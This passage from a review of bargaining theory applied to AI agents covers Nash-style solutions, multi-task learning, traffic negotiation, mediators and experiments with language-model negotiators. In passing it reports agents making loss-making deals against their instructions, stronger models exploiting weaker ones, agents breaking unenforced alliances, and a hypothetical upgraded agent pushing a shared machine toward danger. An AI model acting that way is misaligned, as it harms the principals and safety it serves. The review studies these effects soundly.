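| Self-play, no search | 5.86 | 6.50 | 38.1 |
| Competitive, second | 6.00 | 5.54 | 33.1 |
| Competitive, first | 5.14 | 5.49 | 28.1 |

People playing each other averaged 6.93 points. Games with the fairest agent came close, averaging 6.69 across both sides, but most of the benefit went to the human. The self-play agent's own score was higher than the fairest agent's, although the difference is within the margin of error. A company that sends an agent to negotiate on its behalf might therefore see little reason to use the fair one.

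The fairest agent and the most cooperative agent both used the Nash product in their tree search, and the other three didn't. This suggests that the product may help, but the agents also differed in how they chose opponents during training, and none of the four search agents used the Nash solution to choose them. Li and colleagues say the fairest agent's success could be due to either the product or the mix of opponents it trained against.

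Singh and colleagues train a neural network to propose the Nash solution directly. The network is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible output by removing the noise in steps. It takes each agent's fallback, a budget and a priority weight as inputs, and it outputs a pair of utilities.

If such a model only imitates records of human negotiations, it learns to settle early for mediocre deals. The program therefore adjusts the output during the last 25% to 40% of the steps to increase the Nash product of the two utilities, with a penalty if either falls below the fallback. On synthetic problems, this raised the average Nash product from 24% to 99% of the maximum. On a set of human negotiations over camping supplies, it rose from 6% to 54%, and on Deal or No Deal from 67% to 89%. Both agents got at least their fallback in every case.

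These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the adjustment assumes that the frontier of efficient outcomes is a quarter circle of radius 1. Once the frontier and the fallback are known, an ordinary solver can find the Nash solution. In a real negotiation, the frontier depends on the items and on what each person wants. If two people value every item identically and the whole pool is worth 1 to each, their utilities can't add up to more than 1, but the middle of the arc gives each about 0.71. Someone still has to find a division of the items that gives both people the proposed utilities, and there may not be one.

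### Tasks and groups that share one model

The players in a computed bargain can be tasks rather than agents. In multi-task learning, a single neural network learns several tasks, such as recognising lanes and obstacles for a self-driving car. Each task has a loss, which measures the network's errors on that task, and a gradient, from which the program can calculate how much a small change to the network's parameters would reduce the loss. A change that helps one task often hurts another. If the program just adds up the losses, the task with the largest gradient tends to dominate.

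*Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (Navon, Shamsian and colleagues, 2022) treats every training step as a bargaining problem with the tasks as players. The possible agreements are all parameter changes up to a fixed small size, and the fallback is no change. The utility of a change Δ to task i is gᵢ·Δ, where gᵢ is the task's gradient. This is approximately the reduction in the task's loss.

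The Nash solution maximises the sum of log(gᵢ·Δ). At the best Δ, the slope of this sum must point in the same direction as Δ, because otherwise turning Δ slightly would increase the sum. The slope is the sum of the gradients, each divided by that task's gain, gᵢ·Δ. Apart from its length, the update Δ is therefore a weighted sum of the gradients with weights αᵢ = 1/(gᵢ·Δ), so a task that gains little gets a large weight. The weights and Δ depend on each other, so the program has to solve for them together. With the gradients as the columns of a matrix G, the equation is GᵀGα = 1/α, where 1/α means one divided by each weight.

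For two tasks, the Nash solution is to scale both gradients to length 1 and add them. Suppose the gradients are at right angles and have lengths 10 and 1. If the program adds them without scaling, the first task gets 99.5% of the largest gain a step of that size could give it, and the second gets 10%. Under the Nash rule, each gets 71%.

This happens because the Nash solution is scale invariant, a property Navon and colleagues chose deliberately. They consider Nash's other axioms natural for multi-task learning, but defend scale invariance as useful because it stops one large gradient from dominating. It also gives every task equal influence, which may not be what the designer wants if one task, such as spotting pedestrians, matters more than the others.

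In 2022, the method compared well with its rivals. The researchers measured results against separate networks, each trained on a single task:

- On the prediction of 11 properties of molecules, it was on average 62% worse than separate networks. Adding the losses was 178% worse.
- On three tasks with images of indoor scenes, it was 4% better than separate networks, while adding the losses was 6% worse.
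- On ten tasks for a simulated robot, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 90% for separate networks and 49% for a shared network without any balancing.

In the molecule result, most of the improvement over plain addition comes from removing the effect of the losses' scale. A much simpler method does this by adding the logarithms of the losses, and it ignores conflicts between gradients. It was 78% worse than separate networks but still beat most of the more elaborate methods.

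On the robot tasks, solving for the weights at every step made training more than five times slower than training the unbalanced network. Reusing the weights for 100 steps removed nearly all of this slowdown but lowered the success rate to 87%.

The guarantee that no task loses covers only a small step from the current parameters. A task may still do worse than it would have with its own network. The result of each update becomes the fallback for the next, so training is a long series of small bargains, which may not end where a single bargain over the finished network would.

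*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats the choice of a finished model as a bargain between groups of people who have to share one predictor. If the groups don't agree, they get a simple baseline, such as predicting the average for everyone. The method measures each group's improvement over this baseline as a fraction of the improvement it would get from a model built only for that group. It then chooses the model that makes the smallest of these fractions as large as possible. With two groups, this is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

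In one example, Han and colleagues predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age alone. Age is much more informative for the non-white group, which has about ten times as much to gain. One existing method minimises the largest shortfall between a group's result and the best that group could have had. It gives the non-white group 82% of its possible improvement and the white group −74%, so predictions for the white group are worse than the baseline. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which Han and colleagues use, gives both groups 57%. They prove that it never leaves a group worse off than the baseline, which the existing method does not guarantee.

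### Buying a gap in traffic

Unlike tasks and groups, drivers can reject a bargain. *Pay to change lanes* (Lin, Li and Jabari, 2019) considers a driver, A, who wants to move into a gap in the next lane, just ahead of another driver, B. A saves time if A moves over and B gives way, B saves time if A stays put and B keeps going, and they crash if both insist.

The cars broadcast their positions, speeds and accelerations, along with how much their occupants value an hour of their time. A program uses these numbers to calculate how many seconds each car would save and converts the savings into money. In the researchers' example, A would save 2.26 seconds by changing lanes, which is worth 0.62 cents at $10 an hour. B would save 0.34 seconds by refusing to give way, which is worth 0.23 cents at $25 an hour.

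If the cars can pay each other, they choose the action with the largest total value, which is for A to change lanes. To set the price, the program compares what each car could threaten to do. Both can threaten a crash, which is equally bad for both, so the threats cancel out and the cars split the 0.62 cents evenly. A pays B 0.31 cents, which leaves B better off than if it had kept the gap.

If a car can't or won't pay, the program applies the Nash solution. It assumes that if the cars don't agree, A stays in its lane, B slows down anyway, and neither gains anything. The solution is a lottery that gives each car a 50% chance of going first. A has almost three times as much at stake, but the odds stay even because the Nash solution is scale invariant, meaning that multiplying one car's payoffs by a constant doesn't change the outcome. The lottery produces 0.425 cents of value on average, compared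 with 0.62 cents for the deal with payment.

Lin and colleagues simulated a two-lane road on which a fifth of the cars valued time at $25 an hour and the rest at $10. The cars that valued time more tended to pay money and save time, while the others tended to earn money and lose time. Both groups generally gained overall when time was converted to money. The benefits were largest in heavy traffic that was still moving and close to zero on an empty or jammed road.

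When the researchers made 1% of the cars willing to pay much more, those cars cut their travel time by at most about 38%, because they still got stuck behind the car in front. Measuring both cars' time in dollars makes a payment possible, but people's willingness to pay depends partly on how much money they have, so the driver who pays more may not have more to lose from being late.

The scheme applies only to optional lane changes. Lin and colleagues write that safety "cannot (and should not) be traded", and they keep it out of the negotiation by giving a crash a very large negative payoff for both cars.

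### Routes that neither agent will abandon

A payment for a lane change is over in seconds, but if two agents agree to travel together for longer, one may leave as soon as the arrangement stops helping it. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* deals with this problem for two agents crossing a network of junctions, where each agent has its own start and destination. Some junctions involve a job, such as opening a gate, that takes less time when both agents are there.

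The program considers only pairs of routes from which neither agent could save time by changing its route alone. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium, which is different from the Nash solution. These agreements don't need enforcement, unlike those in the classical theory of cooperative bargaining. At least one equilibrium always exists. In equilibria that involve cooperation, the agents travel separately until they meet, stay together for one unbroken stretch, and then separate for good. For each junction where they could part, at most one equilibrium is worth considering, so a program can list the candidates quickly.

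Agents that cannot sign a binding contract may both arrive later than they would with one. The fastest shared route may pass a junction where one agent would do better to leave early, so the agents have to take a slower detour that removes that incentive.

When there are several equilibria, the agents usually disagree about which is best. The program defines an agent's utility as the time it saves compared with its fastest route alone. If the agents fail to agree, each travels alone. The program then applies the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules to lotteries over the equilibria.

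In simulations on a standard set of grid maps, individual travel times were, on average, nearly identical under all four rules. The utilitarian rule had the lowest total time and the egalitarian rule the highest. The researchers conclude that agents can adopt a shared goal, such as minimising the total, without giving up much individually.

This result helps designers who can't decide between the rules, but it probably depends on the setting. In most of the experiments, the two agents started close together and had destinations close together, so a route that helped one usually helped the other. Both utilities were also measured in time, so nobody had to choose an exchange rate. On the shared machine, where every gain for one agent is a loss for the other, the same four rules give speeds from 0.5 to 0.618. Averages over many maps can also hide cases in which the rules give different results.

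Choosing some rule mattered more because agents that failed to coordinate had more to lose when more than half the junctions rewarded cooperation. In those cases, the worst equilibrium became much worse compared with the best possible total.

### Delegating to a mediator

Another way to coordinate is to let a third party act for the agents that want its help. In *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator*, McAleer, Dennis and colleagues (2021) propose a program that does this, called a Pareto mediator. Each agent submits the action it would take on its own and indicates whether it wants to delegate. The mediator calculates what each delegating agent would get if everyone took their submitted actions. It then looks for new actions for the delegating agents that maximize their total utility without giving any of them less than the submitted actions would. It can't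 change the actions of agents that haven't delegated.

The mediator follows the utilitarian rule with a fallback added. Suppose the task agent submits full speed, the safety agent submits a stop, and both delegate. The submitted commands would jam the machine, which is worth 0 to each agent, so the mediator only has to make sure that neither gets less than 0. It chooses half speed. If the task agent's programmer doubles all of its utilities, the mediator chooses full speed instead. The safety agent then gets 0, which satisfies the guarantee, so an agent can be protected from loss and still gain nothing by delegating.

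The mediator can also solve a prisoner's dilemma. In McAleer and colleagues' version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. When both players submit "defect" and delegate to the mediator, it makes them both cooperate, and each gets 2 instead of 1. If one submits "cooperate" and the other "defect", the mediator can't change the outcome, because mutual cooperation would reduce the defector's payoff from 3 to 2. The players therefore do best by submitting "defect" and letting the mediator replace it.

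With two players, an agent that delegates never does worse than if it had taken the same action itself, whatever the other player does. With more players, in some games an agent does better by not delegating.

An older kind of mediator pushes agents to delegate by using the ones that have delegated to punish the rest. The punishment also hurts the punishers, and it continues until every agent has delegated. McAleer and colleagues compared this mediator with the Pareto mediator in Cleanup, a game in which two learning agents collect apples that stop growing unless someone cleans a river. The agents never learned to delegate to the punishing mediator, but they learned to always delegate to the Pareto mediator. Their average reward and the lower of their two rewards then both rose well above what they got without it. However, the Pareto mediator in this game followed a strategy trained for the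 largest joint reward, so the experiment didn't test the no-loss calculation.

A simulation of restaurant bookings tested what happens when the mediator has the wrong utilities. The simulation estimated people's tastes from Yelp reviews. When the estimates were accurate, the mediator did almost as well as a central planner that assigned everyone a table. The researchers then added private tastes that outweighed the estimates. The central planner did badly because it often sent people to restaurants they didn't want. Since people could book for themselves, the mediator did much better than the planner and slightly better than having no mediator. When the estimates are wrong, the calculated guarantee no longer holds, and the agents' main protection is that they can refuse to delegate.

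### Who supplies the numbers

All of these systems assume that the agents can trust whoever does the calculation. Two cars with the same inputs need little trust, because both can calculate the price of a lane change and compare their answers. A lottery requires more, because it needs a source of randomness that neither car controls. The Pareto mediator requires the most, because it needs access to its clients' utilities and control over their actions. A client that sees only its own result can't tell whether the mediator has favoured another client.

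The inputs also have to be truthful. In multi-task learning, the program calculates the gradients itself, so they can't be misreported. Li and colleagues' agents guess the other side's values from its behaviour, but the cars on Lin and colleagues' road report their own value of time, and the basic model assumes that these reports are accurate.

Finally, the designer of these systems chooses the fallback, which doesn't always match what would happen without a deal. The two agents on the network might not travel alone if talks failed, because one of them could often save time by joining the other's route uninvited. For the cars, changing the fallback changes the price. Suppose B has the right of way, so that without a deal A stays in its lane and B saves its 0.34 seconds. The deal then adds only 0.39 cents of value, and splitting that evenly means A pays 0.425 cents instead of 0.31. If the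 cars can't make payments, there is no deal, because B would gain nothing from a coin flip.

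## Bargains negotiated by language-model agents

Language-model agents can negotiate without a formula. Each agent gets a description of what its principal wants, and the agents exchange offers and arguments in ordinary sentences until they agree or run out of time. Walmart already uses such agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026).

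This process doesn't guarantee the Nash solution, or even an efficient deal. But researchers usually choose the payoffs in an experiment, so they can calculate the best possible deals and see how close the agents come.

### Batteries and diesel generators

*Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Two agents had a say in how to run the same equipment on a simulated power network. The cost agent's goal was to supply electricity cheaply, and the resilience agent's was to keep reserves for an outage. In the evening hour studied, the cost agent's preferred plan was to run two diesel generators at full power and drain two large batteries. The resilience agent's preferred plan was to keep the generators off and charge the batteries.

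Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and neither had access to the other's objective. Ordinary software calculated each agent's ideal settings. To make a counter-offer, the model chose a flexibility factor between 0 and 1, and the software found the way to move the agent that far towards the current compromise with the least loss to its own objective.

The researchers tried three modes of negotiation. In direct talks, the agents sent offers to each other. In mediated talks, a third language model collected the proposals and suggested compromises. In the fixed procedure, a conventional program did the mediator's job by calculating a weighted average of the proposals:

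c = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) / (w₁ + w₂)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the agents' latest proposals, and w₁ and w₂ are weights that are supposed to reward flexibility. Both weights start at 1. In later rounds, an agent's weight is the distance of its first proposal from the previous average, divided by the distance of its latest proposal from that average. An agent that has come halfway to that average therefore gets a weight of 2.

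On a machine with a single dial, the weighted average of the two agents' proposals stays the same however much either agent concedes. If the task agent opens at full speed (1) and the safety agent at 0, the average is 0.5. If the task agent then comes down to 0.75, its weight doubles, but its proposal is half as far from the average. These effects cancel out, so the average stays at 0.5.

With several settings, an agent can gain influence by conceding on the ones it cares about least. Suppose the two generators are one setting and the two batteries are another. The opening proposals average 0.3 megawatts of diesel power with the batteries idle. If the cost agent halves its diesel request and the resilience agent keeps its proposal unchanged, the cost agent's weight rises to 1.34. The new average is 0.17 megawatts of diesel power, with the batteries discharging at 0.05 megawatts. The cost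 agent has given up some diesel, which matters less to it than the batteries do, and moved them in its preferred direction.

The real negotiations ended in a similar region. The researchers ran each mode 20 times from the same starting conditions, and the results clustered around very little diesel and a modest battery discharge. In the one randomly chosen trial they published for each mode, direct talks reached a deal in 5 rounds and mediated talks in 9.

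The fixed procedure reached its limit of 10 rounds without a deal. The resilience agent had cut its flexibility factor from 0.3 to 0.02 because it would not switch from charging the batteries to discharging them. When there is no deal by the limit, the program imposes its last weighted average, so the resilience agent could not block an outcome by refusing to agree.

Poudel and colleagues scored each agent from 0 for its worst possible outcome to 1 for its best.

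| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the opening proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Direct talks | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Fixed procedure | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On average, both agents did better in direct talks than under the fixed procedure. Direct talks also repeatedly ended on or near the efficient frontier, but the division between the agents varied a lot. Poudel and colleagues conclude that adding structure makes outcomes more consistent and fairer but somewhat less efficient.

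The fairness part of this conclusion depends on comparing the two agents' scores within each trial. The averages don't show it, since the gap between the agents' average scores is 0.07 for both direct talks and the fixed procedure, and 0.12 with the mediator. An operator who repeats the negotiation every hour might reasonably care more about the averages. However, all the trials cover the same hour, so they measure the effect of the model's own randomness but not of different prices or battery levels.

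### Dividing a road

In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had one agent bargain for all the self-driving cars on a road and another for all the human-driven cars. The agents divided the width of the road between the two groups. Both ran on Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model from Google.

In each round, an agent privately records the share it is aiming for, then announces a public claim with a message. If the two claims add up to no more than the whole road, each group gets what its agent claimed, and any unclaimed space goes to nobody. If the agents haven't agreed after five rounds, the groups share the road in proportion to their traffic. Each extra round reduces the value of the result by 10%.

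The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to find a division that was fair to both groups. They tested 45 mixes of traffic, three times each, with and without a briefing on traffic flow and safety. This made 1,080 trials. The results with the briefing were:

| Agent for self-driving cars | Agent for human-driven cars | Reached agreement | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
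| Aggressive | Aggressive | 32% | 3.8 |
| Aggressive | Fair | 55% | 2.8 |
| Fair | Aggressive | 84% | 1.8 |
| Fair | Fair | 99% | 1.1 |

Zhou and colleagues counted a deal as efficient if the agents claimed more than 80% of the road. Only 73% of the fair pairs' trials passed this test, because both agents often asked for too little. Aggressive pairs rarely agreed, but 42 of their 43 deals passed. The test is lenient, since a deal can pass with 15% of the road unclaimed. The settlement rule is partly responsible for this waste, because it didn't share out what the agents left unclaimed.

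The road loses 34% of its value over five rounds, so the aggressive agents would have had much more to share if they had agreed immediately. In one failed trial, self-driving cars made up seven-ninths of the traffic. The self-driving cars' agent lowered its claim from 0.85 to 0.65 while the other agent raised its claim from 0.30 to 0.50, so the claims added up to 1.15 in every round. By the end, the first agent was asking for less than the 0.78 it would get from the fallback. If each group's utility is simply its share of the road, the Nash solution in the first round would have given 0.68 to the first agent and 0.32 to the second, which is close to the second agent's opening claim.

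When aggressive agents did agree, the smaller group tended to get a larger share of the road than its share of the traffic. On average, self-driving cars got 4.6 percentage points more than their traffic share when they were the minority and 9.1 points less when they were the majority. The Nash solution also favors the smaller group, because the fallback is proportional to traffic but the agents split the savings from a quick deal equally. It would give a group with a quarter of the traffic 34% of the road. But a preference for even splits could produce the same pattern, so this doesn't show that the model had worked out the value of the fallback.

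Only 1 of the 15 aggressive pairs with equal traffic for both groups reached a deal, compared with 35% of the others. In theory, equal traffic should have made a deal easiest to reach, because an even split was the obvious answer.

The safety briefing, which explained that human drivers react more slowly and need more space, had mixed effects. When a fair agent represented the human drivers and an aggressive one represented the self-driving cars, 70% of trials ended in agreement without the briefing and 55% with it. In the negotiation records, the agent for the human drivers used the briefing to justify larger claims, which Zhou and colleagues consider a plausible explanation for the difference. When both agents were fair, the briefing raised the share of trials that passed the efficiency test from 56% to 73%.

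Fewer agreements aren't necessarily a bad result. If human drivers do need more room, their agent may have been right to insist on it. The experiment can't show whether it was, because it measures road space and delay but not accidents.

### People, language models and a purpose-built trader

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares these agents with 216 people who traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player started with ten chips of every colour. Green chips were worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player had private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. A player who valued blue chips at $0.20 each could trade them for green chips with someone who valued them at $0.90, and they could both gain.

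Each player could propose three trades, and the participants received their gains in real money. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a conventional program that assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, then rules out values that don't fit the responses.

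Each score is a percentage of the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off than at the start. The Bayesian agents achieved 74–80%, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o achieved 62% and people 59%, a negligible difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved only 42–45% across the versions of the game.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals but traded differently. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and other models readily accepted. The Bayesian agents made demanding offers that the other players often refused.

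A player who gives up many chips in an early trade may be unable to make a better trade later. In one game, a player gave up nine red chips for a gain of $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered a trade worth $2.00 for ten red chips, but the player had only one left. GPT-4o often ended up in this position.

Each group contained only one kind of player, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-4o would do against people or Bayesian agents. A demanding player might well take most of the gains when bargaining with a generous one. The models also date from 2024. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in scenarios from an MBA negotiation course.

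Language-model agents can get good results despite weak strategy. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that they can usually state what the other side wants but don't reliably use this knowledge when they trade concessions over several turns. Opening offers and a habit of accommodating the other side influenced the talks more than this knowledge did.

Outside a laboratory, agents also have to find out what their own principals want. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about their reading tastes. Claude agents then traded the books for them. Across pairs of books, an agent's preference matched its principal's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, and less because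 of how the agents traded.

### A buyer who knows more than the seller

Liang and Xu studied a negotiation between two agents. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60. The buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, but the seller considers both equally likely. They have to agree on an order size and a total payment.

An unsold unit loses as much as a sold unit earns, so the most profitable order equals average demand. This gives a joint profit of about $2,160 when demand is high and $960 when it is low. A buyer with high demand can try to pay less by acting as if demand were low.

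For comparison, Liang and Xu calculated a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each side correctly updates its beliefs after every offer and neither could do better, given those beliefs, by changing its own strategy. Rubinstein's solution is the counterpart for bargaining in which nothing is hidden. In equilibrium, the two sides reach a deal in 1.25 rounds on average.

Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 main trials, each model negotiated against a copy of itself. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the best possible joint profit, before counting any cost of delay.

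| Models | Share of best joint profit | Average rounds | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest three | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle three | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest three | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

The agents took more rounds than in equilibrium, partly because of the sellers' opening offers. In equilibrium, a seller who goes first makes an offer that only a high-demand buyer would accept, so the buyer's reply reveals its demand. The language-model sellers instead proposed about 60 units on average, halfway between the two possibilities, which suited neither kind of buyer.

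The experiment also reduced the agents' payoffs for every extra round. After this penalty, the agents kept 66% of the best joint profit, compared with 96% in equilibrium. Some penalties were severe, taking up to 60% of an agent's remaining payoff per round. Software can complete a round in seconds, so Liang and Xu treat this result as a stress test, not an estimate of real losses.

The loss-making deals are a more practical concern, because all the agents had instructions to refuse them. Most came from two older models that don't reason step by step before answering. GPT-4o-mini made such deals in 36% of its negotiations and Qwen2.5-14B in 20%. Usually, the buyer paid more than the goods would bring in. A company that uses a cheap model for thousands of small contracts could prevent such deals by having a program recalculate each side's profit before a deal takes effect.

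Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, built a related safeguard that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before delivering it. They tested two models, with 30 trials in each condition. In free-form talks, the models reached agreement in about 97% and 93% of trials. Requiring a set format for offers and replies raised both figures to 100%, a small improvement on an easy task, and the message checks made the outcomes less variable. In a three-party allocation task, only 4% of trials succeeded.

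### Telling an agent how patient to be

In Rubinstein's model, the more patient player gets the larger share. Liang and Xu tested this with language models by telling both agents how quickly each one's payoff would shrink. The shares shifted in the predicted direction, but by less than predicted. When the buyer was much less patient than the seller, the language-model buyers got 40% of the profit, compared with 13% in equilibrium. When the buyer was much more patient, they got 71%, compared with 91% in equilibrium. All nine language models divided the profit more evenly than the equilibrium did in these extreme cases.

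Liang and Xu found that the models' strength, the level of demand, who went first and patience together explained only 15% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. It shifts the average share a lot but doesn't make individual deals predictable. The calculation left out which company had made the model, although this turned out to matter.

A principal can tell its agent to be more or less patient than the principal is. To test whether this benefits the principal, Liang and Xu fixed the other agent's discount factor at 0.9, so its payoff fell by 10% per round. They gave the principal's own agent a factor of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, then calculated the payoff using the principal's true level of patience.

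For sellers, the results roughly fit the theory. If the principal's true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models did best on average when the prompt exaggerated it to 0.9. If it was 0.9, all nine did best with the true figure, which was also the highest tested.

Buyers were less consistent. With a true discount factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better when the prompt made them less patient. With a prompted factor of 0.7, GPT-5-mini gained 234 and GPT-4o-mini gained 278, each more than a tenth of the maximum joint profit of about 2,160. A designer who relied on Rubinstein's formula would have chosen the wrong setting for these models.

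The experiment made exaggeration unusually easy, because the other agent learned the false figure from its own instructions and had no reason to doubt it. Liang and Xu let only one principal at a time adjust its agent, so they didn't test what happens when both exaggerate. The effects on the division might cancel out and leave them with longer talks.

### When one agent is more capable

A more capable model can help both sides by finding more efficient deals, or it can help its own principal at the other's expense. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found both effects in more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The agents divided items, negotiated treaties or decided which public projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by the models' ratings on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

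More capable agents reached more efficient deals, but they also took more from weaker agents. Some current models are strong enough to take more than a fair share. The thesis version, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), defines the fair share as the Nash solution for the first two games. For public projects, it uses a rule under which those who value a project more pay more of its cost. The signs of exploitation were strongest in the item and treaty games, although treaty bargaining was more stable than the other games when agents differed in capability.

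A conference abstract of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that more capability did not always produce better results in highly competitive games. Giving a model more time to reason didn't reliably help either. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) concludes that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. The newer studies make that hard to accept as a general rule, but the benefit of a more capable model does seem to depend on the game.

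Liang and Xu also found both effects. In their main trials, stronger models created more joint profit. When they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 got 65% of the profit as the seller and 52% as the buyer. These mixed pairs were about as efficient as pairs of identical models, so GPT-5-mini's principal got a smaller share of a similar total.

Liang and Xu matched the strongest model from each of three companies against the other two, and found that overall strength poorly predicted which model would gain.

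| Model | Average share as buyer | Average share as seller |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 67% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 55% | 43% |

Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. When it negotiated with itself, the buyer got 91%, and its matches against other models showed that this was mostly because the seller was weak. A company that tests an agent only against copies of itself can't tell whether such a result comes from a strong buyer or a weak seller.

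Experiments with real goods gave similar results. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents, each with $100 to spend, bought and sold employees' belongings for a week. According to Liang and Xu's summary, more capable agents sold for more and bought for less. When Anthropic reran the book market from Project Swap with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

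Prompts can still matter. For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. MIT Sloan reports that it drew entrants from more than 40 countries and involved over 180,000 negotiations. Liang and Xu cite it as evidence that warm language affects the outcome of open-ended talks. In their own, more structured setting, limiting agents to numerical offers lowered the agreement rate from 98.9% to 96.4% and joint profit from 95.4% to 92.8% of the maximum. The differences between companies' models remained, so persuasive language can't be their only cause.

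Suppose the company that runs the shared machine upgrades the task agent's model because output brings in money, but leaves the safety agent on an older one. The negotiated speed could rise even though nobody decided to accept more danger. The effect would be similar to giving the task agent a larger exponent in the weighted Nash solution, but without anyone seeing the change in weight.

### Deals that nobody enforces

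In the experiments above, a deal takes effect once the agents agree. *Cooperate to Compete* (Gonzalez, 2026) studies agreements that players can break, using a game of conquest in which each player has a secret objective and the first to achieve it wins. Players can negotiate in private and form alliances, but an alliance may stop being useful as soon as one member gets close to winning.

The study covers more than 1,100 games and 16,000 private conversations. People were significantly less reliable partners than language-model agents. They also preferred simpler deals and bargained harder, accepting 56.3% of deals without a counter-offer, compared with 67.6% for the language models.

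Reliability makes an agent a valuable partner, but being reliable and accepting deals easily may not help it win. When Gonzalez used these differences to write new prompts for the agents, their win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. Only one player can reach its objective first, so the other players won less often. Principals who want to win have a reason to make similar changes, and if they all do, the agents may lose some of the habits that made them good partners.

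It would therefore be risky to rely on an agent to keep a deal on the shared machine voluntarily. A task agent that agrees to run at half speed might do so with one prompt but not with another, while a controller that locks the speed works with either. Where no lock is available, the agents can limit themselves to deals that neither would gain by breaking, as the two travellers on the network of junctions did.

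### Results that depend on the model

The power-grid study used only Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the road-space study used only Gemma 3 12B. Other models might behave very differently. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 standard games. The models behaved similarly in games that require players to coordinate, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. These rates also changed unpredictably between versions of the same model, and scores on capability tests did not predict them.

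Models can behave differently even when bidding honestly is their best strategy. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidders can't gain by misstating what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects only whether they win. One model bid its exact value in all 30 trials. The other did so in only one trial, but its bids were close enough to its true values that the item still always went to the agent that valued it most.

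Comparisons of many models are therefore more useful for choosing an agent, if they name the models tested. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a comparison of five leading models but does not name the models or the winner.

Some findings from the single-model studies should carry over to other models because they follow from the rules of the negotiation. With two agents and one dial, the power-grid study's weighted average stays at the midpoint whichever models make the proposals, as long as the proposals are on opposite sides of it. Under Zhou and colleagues' settlement rule, any pair of agents that claims too little road will waste the rest. Agreement rates don't follow from the rules, so a company that replaced Gemma with another model, or just installed an update, would have to measure them again.

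## What happens if no deal is reached, and how threats use it

The Nash solution sets the shared machine's speed to 0.577 because a breakdown in talks would jam it and leave both agents with nothing. Suppose an engineer adds a backup controller that preserves half the task agent's output during a jam. A jam is still as dangerous as full speed, so the fallback changes from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0). The danger at each speed and the agents' preferences stay the same, but the task agent now has less to lose if talks fail. The Nash solution now maximises (x − 0.5)(1 − x²), whose slope, 1 + x − 3x², is zero at a speed of 0.768. This raises the danger from 0.333 to 0.589.

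Now suppose the machine stops safely when talks fail. The fallback is then (0, 1), and 1 is the most the safety agent can get. Any speed above zero would give it less, so it never agrees to let the machine move.

| If talks fail | Fallback | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine jams | (0, 0) | 0.577 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.5 |
| The task agent keeps half its output | (0.5, 0) | 0.768 | 0.771 | 0.823 | 0.5 |
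| The machine stops, with some danger | (0, 0.5) | 0.408 | 0.437 | 0.366 | 0.5 |
| The machine stops safely | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the jam as the fallback, the speeds under the four rules differ by at most 0.118. Changing the fallback moves the Nash speed by up to 0.768, so an engineer who sets the fallback may have more influence than the committee that chooses the rule. In the last row, the safety agent would refuse the utilitarian speed.

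If the default is already efficient, bargaining won't change it. For example, if the machine runs at 0.3 whenever the agents disagree, any other speed makes one of them worse off. That agent refuses, so the machine stays at 0.3.

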